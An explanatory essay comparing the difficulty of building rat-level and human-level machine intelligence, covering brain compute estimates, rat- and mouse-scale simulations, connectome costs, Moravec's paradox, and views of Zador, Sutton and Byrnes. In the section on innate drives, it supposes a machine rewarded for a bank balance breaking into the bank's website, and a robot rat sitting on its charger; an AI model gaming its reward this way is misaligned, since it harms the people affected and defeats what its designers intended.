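Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than 30 experts on how many arithmetic operations a second a computer would need to match a human brain at any mental task. He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. A person has about 86 billion neurons and a rat about 200 million, so in proportion a rat would need:

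10¹⁵ × 200 million ÷ 86 billion = about 2 × 10¹²

Scaling by brain size would be less reliable, because the relation between a brain structure's mass and its number of neurons differs between groups of mammals, and even between parts of one brain (*Cellular scaling rules for the brain of afrotherians*).

Carlsmith's preferred method can also be applied to a rat directly. It counts the signals that reach synapses each second and allows some arithmetic for each one. He assumes that a neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second and that each signal needs 1 to 100 operations. If a rat's neurons have 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, the range is:

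- low: 200 million × 1,000 × 0.1 × 1 = 2 × 10¹⁰
- high: 200 million × 10,000 × 1 × 100 = 2 × 10¹⁴

The central estimate could therefore be 100 times too high or too low, or even further off. Extrapolating from one very detailed model of a single neuron gives about 10²¹ operations a second for a human brain. The same proportion gives 2 × 10¹⁸ for a rat, more than five times what the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku can do. Carlsmith thinks there is a less than 10% chance that a human brain needs more than 10²¹, and he finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger than those for higher ones.

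In 2020, a V100 graphics chip cost about $10,000 and could do up to 10¹⁴ operations a second. That is more than 40 times the central estimate for a rat, and three of them would be enough for the top of the ordinary range. Newer chips are several times faster.

Memory is a tighter limit than arithmetic. At one byte per synapse, a rat's brain would take up 200 billion to 2 trillion bytes, which is too much for a single V100. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* estimates that even the simplest simulation of a mouse's 70 million neurons would need about 20 graphics chips, mostly because of the time spent moving data. At the same number of neurons per chip, a rat would need about 60, which a well-funded laboratory could afford.

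Training takes much more computing than running the finished machine. A year of a rat's life at the central estimate comes to about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations, or eight days on one V100 at full speed. If the machine learned 1,000 times more slowly than a rat, and so needed 1,000 rat-years of practice, 1,000 chips could provide it in eight days. If it needed a million rat-years, the same chips would take 23 years. Real chips rarely reach full speed, and simulating the rat's surroundings would take additional computing. Hardware therefore becomes a serious obstacle only if the learning method is extremely wasteful or someone tries to rerun a large part of evolution. A better learning method or starting point would help more than a faster computer.

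The roboticist Hans Moravec based his forecasts partly on computing power. In his 1999 book *Robot*, he expected robots with mouse-like minds around 2020, running at about 100 billion instructions a second. These robots mainly had to learn from simple rewards and punishments while doing useful work, which is much less than a real mouse does. Computers that fast existed by 2020, but no such general-purpose robot was in common use. Carlsmith points out that Moravec knew computers alone would not be enough and gave further reasons to expect that the software would be developed.

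### Rat-sized simulations

News reports sometimes describe a simulation as having the scale of a rat's or mouse's brain. This means it has a similar number of neurons, which is a very poor guide to what it can do.

Modha (2007), in *FAQs and Summary*, describes a "rat-scale" model of the cortex that his team at IBM ran on a supercomputer with 32,768 processors. It had 55 million simple neurons and 442 billion synapses. The program updated every neuron once a millisecond, but updated a synapse only when a neuron at one end of it fired. The team had to fit each synapse into about 16 bytes:

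442 billion × 16 bytes = about 7 trillion bytes

The simulation nearly filled the computer's 8 trillion bytes of memory. When the neurons fired once a second on average, the computer took nine seconds to simulate one second of activity.

The computer could do 92 trillion operations a second, about 40 times the central estimate for a whole rat. Yet the model couldn't look for food or avoid anything. It had no body, and the team had connected its neurons in a random pattern. Its learning rule let synapses change with activity, but it had no experience to learn from. Modha says it is not a rat brain.

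A newer simulation is much more realistic. University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) describes a model of a whole mouse cortex, run on the Fugaku supercomputer, with almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. The researchers based it on measurements of real cells and connections from the Allen Institute. Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire that the model divides each neuron into hundreds of interacting parts. The computer took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity.

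Fugaku is more than 4,000 times as fast as IBM's machine was, but this model has less than a fifth as many neurons and runs more slowly, because each neuron is so detailed. It still can't behave like a mouse. Its cortex can't learn, because its connections don't change with experience. The model also leaves out the effects of neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine that alter how whole groups of neurons work) and receives only crude sensory input. It covers only the cortex, so it lacks the hypothalamus and brainstem, which on Byrnes's account supply the instincts.

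Arkhipov himself says that a model of this size need not be "complete or accurate". The project may be useful for both its aims, studying diseases and understanding the brain. As evidence about rat-level intelligence, the two simulations mostly confirm that enough neurons and a fast enough computer are not sufficient.

### What it would cost to copy a mouse

A faithful copy of a real brain might behave like the animal even if nobody understood how the brain worked. Schons calls this emulation. Instincts would be copied along with the wiring, so no one would have to write them as rules or find suitable training data.

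Researchers have done this on a very small scale with flies. In 2024, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, built a model that reproduced parts of two instincts, feeding and grooming, largely from the wiring diagram of all 140,000 neurons in a fruit fly's brain. When they activated the model's taste neurons as sugar would, the activity spread through the network much as it does in real flies and produced the signals for feeding. However, the researchers had silenced most of the brain so that it wouldn't interfere, and the model could not fly, court or learn.

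A complete wiring diagram, or connectome, of a mouse would be a much larger job. Schons reports that in 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that the images would cost $200–300 million and that paying people to check the traced connections would cost another $7–21 billion. The work could take up to 17 years. Wellcome's *Scaling connectomics* recommends a whole mouse connectome as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years.

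Schons now thinks about $100 million and five years would be enough to map a whole mouse brain. One new technique swells brain tissue to twenty times its normal size, so that cheaper light microscopes can replace electron microscopes. Another labels neurons in different colours. AI software also now does much of the tracing and checking that made up most of the old estimate. The new figures are projections, since nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain this way.

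*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that mapping a connectome will cost about $1 per neuron by 2030, compared with about $16,000 in 1986. At that price, a mouse connectome would cost $70 million and a rat connectome $200 million. A working emulation would cost more. *大脑模拟现状 2025 速览* (2025), the Chinese edition of the same summary, lists a first mouse connectome among projects costing $100 million or more, and a serious attempt to emulate a mouse brain among those costing $1 billion or more.

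The extra money would go largely on measuring what neurons do. A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not exactly how each one responds to its inputs or how its connections change with learning. Schons says that optical methods can record about a million neurons 20 times a second. Recording all of a mouse's neurons 200 times a second would produce:

70 million × 200 = 14 billion measurements a second

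This is 700 times as many as current methods can make. Even for the worm *C. elegans*, the best recordings cover only about half of its 302 neurons, and only while the worm can't move. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* describes a widening gap between researchers' ability to map wiring and their ability to record activity, and suggests first working out which details matter in animals with fewer than a million neurons.

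Schons expects the first emulations of flies or young fish within years and of people within decades, but gives no firm date for mice. Mapping a mouse connectome in five years would not mean that a mouse could be emulated in five years, because an emulation would also need a body and an environment. It would also be a poor basis for a robot that didn't need to court mates or nurse young, since removing those instincts would require understanding the copied wiring.

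With this method, a rat would be far easier than a person because it has about 430 times fewer neurons. Many writers on the order of difficulty think the opposite is true of machines that engineers design.

### Why the animal part might be harder

Moravec gave the best-known argument for this view. *A critique of pure learning* quotes him as saying that the sensory and motor parts of the human brain hold a billion years of experience about how to survive, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and believed that it works only because the older, mostly unconscious knowledge supports it. In his view, people find reasoning hard and seeing easy because they have had so little time to get good at reasoning. The mismatch between what is hard for people and what is hard for machines became known as Moravec's paradox.

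Zador applies the argument to mice and concludes that the gap between a mouse and a person may be much smaller than the gap between the AI of 2019 and a mouse. Our ancestors of 500 million years ago may have been about as intelligent as sharks. The basic organisation of the neocortex was in place by about 100 million years ago, when the first placental mammals appeared, while modern humans appeared only a few hundred thousand years ago. He knows of no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental biological principle that a mouse's brain lacks.

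Neuron counts fit fairly well with the idea that much of the step from other animals to humans may have been a matter of adding hardware. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain follows the same rules as other primate brains for how many neurons its parts contain, and is remarkable mainly for its total. But rats are not primates, and similar proportions of neurons don't show that the neurons are connected in similar ways.

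The argument from age is weaker. Evolution took 500 million years to produce a mouse, but it had no such goal and could not reuse a good design from another lineage, copy a trained brain or test a million variants overnight. A trait may be old because it is hard to produce or because animals needed it early. Walking on four legs is far older than arithmetic, yet engineers now routinely train robots to do it in simulation. The age of a skill may be a reasonable first guess about its difficulty, but the guess can be wrong when a good simulator is available.

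In 2022, Zador and colleagues extended the argument to a research programme. They wrote that most of the work in developing general AI could be matching animals' perception and movement, and that the remaining step to human-level intelligence would be considerably smaller. They also expected that a system that faithfully reproduced one species' behaviour might be easy to adapt to others, because most animals share many basic skills. The deer mice provide some support for this, since a few changes to an existing design were enough to lengthen a burrow.

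Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, co-wrote the paper, and his current position is compatible with it. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026) reports that he considers large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. His claim concerns one route to human abilities and doesn't imply that a rat's instincts are the main thing missing.

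### Sutton's squirrel

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, told Patel in a September 2025 interview (*Richard Sutton*) that if we understood a squirrel, we would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence, and that language is "just a small veneer on the surface".

Sutton's view resembles the reader's comment that rat intelligence is the hard part, but the commenter was thinking of a rat's many instincts. Sutton thinks the important thing about a squirrel is that it learns all its life from the results of its actions. He says language models learn from records of what people did and don't change when something unexpected happens. If he is right, the difficult part of building a rat-level machine is the general learner, which the commenter expected to be easier than the instincts.

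Mice learned the labyrinth quickly, which is a reason to take Sutton seriously. But they also had innate advantages there, so a better learning rule might not be enough to match them.

Patel objected that humans can do things no squirrel can because they learn from other people. He gave the example of hunting seals in the Arctic, which involves too many steps for anyone to work out alone, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton agreed, but called imitation a small addition to trial-and-error learning and prediction. The commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* argues that the two were talking past each other, because Patel's model of intelligence was science and mathematics while Sutton's was a human infant.

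Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that Sutton thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. It is unclear how anyone could measure such a fraction, but it is a larger share than "a small veneer" suggests.

### Which drives a general intelligence needs

Byrnes replied to the commenter that people have social instincts rats lack. He expects those instincts to be harder to understand than the cortex, so he disagrees with the idea that everything humans have beyond rats is easy. But he doesn't think a machine needs those instincts to be generally intelligent, so its builders could leave them out.

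He sorts the innate drives that a machine might have into three categories:

- Category A contains whatever a general intelligence can't do without. He suggests curiosity, perhaps a tendency to pay attention to useful things such as human language, and signals that help to set up the learner.
- Category B contains the rest of what people have, including affection, guilt, a sense of fairness, disgust, hunger and fear of spiders.
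- Category C contains drives that no animal has, such as a drive to design a better solar cell or to increase a company's bank balance.

Curiosity may be necessary only at the start. An experienced machine that is trying to build a better solar cell will look for information because it has learned that information helps. A machine without experience hasn't learned this, so it needs a built-in drive to explore. Curiosity might also need direction, because otherwise the machine could spend forever finding patterns in clouds. Byrnes thinks Category A might take a competent researcher only a few attempts, or might turn out to be extremely hard.

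His main evidence that social instincts belong in Category B is that some people have very unusual ones and are still generally intelligent. He mentions high-functioning sociopaths, who can understand science and carry out elaborate plans, as well as people with autism or schizophrenia and a woman without an amygdala. This is good evidence that no single, typical set of social instincts is necessary, but it doesn't show that a mind could develop without any. All of these people still had hunger, pain and many other drives, and they grew up among people who taught them.

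The categories help explain why people disagree about how hard a rat-level machine would be. A replica would need all of the rat's Category B drives. A machine that only had to match a rat's abilities could replace some of those drives with inventions from Category C, and a flexible learner might need only Category A. Mice's urge to explore a maze before they have found any reward is a good candidate for Category A, so studying rodents could be useful even to someone who doesn't want to build a replica.

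Drives in Category C are easy to invent but can go wrong. Byrnes expects a reward for increasing a bank balance would work well until the machine became clever enough to borrow money or break into the bank's website. A robot rat rewarded for a full battery might sit on its charger all day. Natural selection has acted against such faults in hunger for a long time, because animals that never left their food had fewer young.

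### What the evidence from 2026 adds

If reasoning is the easy part, machines should have mastered it before they could do what animals do. This has largely happened in mathematics. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems. The best score on the original version in July 2025 was about 5%. Robots have advanced less evenly. In the independent tests on the SO-101 arm, trained policies could usually move a pen but rarely managed to sort objects by colour.

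This fits Moravec's prediction about the order but counts against part of his explanation. He thought that reasoning works only because sensorimotor knowledge supports it, and Zador likewise expected human abilities to come easily once the foundation was solid. Language models became good at mathematics without first becoming good at anything a mouse does. One possible reply is that the foundation came from people's writing, which already reflects a lifetime of seeing and moving. This reply fits Karpathy's remark to Patel that developers are not building animals but "ghosts" that imitate people's documents.

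Mathematics also has practical advantages unrelated to how old or finely tuned a skill is. People have written down a great deal of mathematics, but nobody has recorded much of what a wild rat does. A computer can check many answers automatically and try again at once, while a robot that drops a cup has to wait for someone to pick the cup up. Similarly, Sutton says that mathematics is mostly computing the consequences of assumptions, while the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned from it.

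The robots' failures aren't much evidence about instincts either. An arm that can't sort objects by colour has a problem with seeing, moving or following instructions, not with fear or mating. Better robots would show that the sensorimotor part was becoming easier, but the long list of survival behaviours could still be hard. A robot with every drive a rat has could also fail because it controlled its paws poorly.

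The contrast is therefore moderate evidence that some of what humans have beyond rats is easier to build than a rat, at least with the data and methods now available. It is only weak evidence for the commenter's explanation, that a rat is hard to build because of its long list of finely tuned instincts. Mathematics is also only part of the difference between people and rats, and a machine that solves hard mathematical problems may still lack people's social instincts or their ability to keep learning from a day's work.

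Building an artificial mathematician and building an artificial rat are largely different goals. AI companies have put huge amounts of computing and text into systems that answer questions, because customers pay for answers. No one has made a comparable effort to build a machine that can live in a changing habitat, and Psikharpax's team could not get the money for the body it had planned. A fairer comparison would give a rat-like robot similar amounts of practice, recorded behaviour and engineering time. If it still couldn't keep itself running for a month, the case that rats are intrinsically harder to build would be much stronger.
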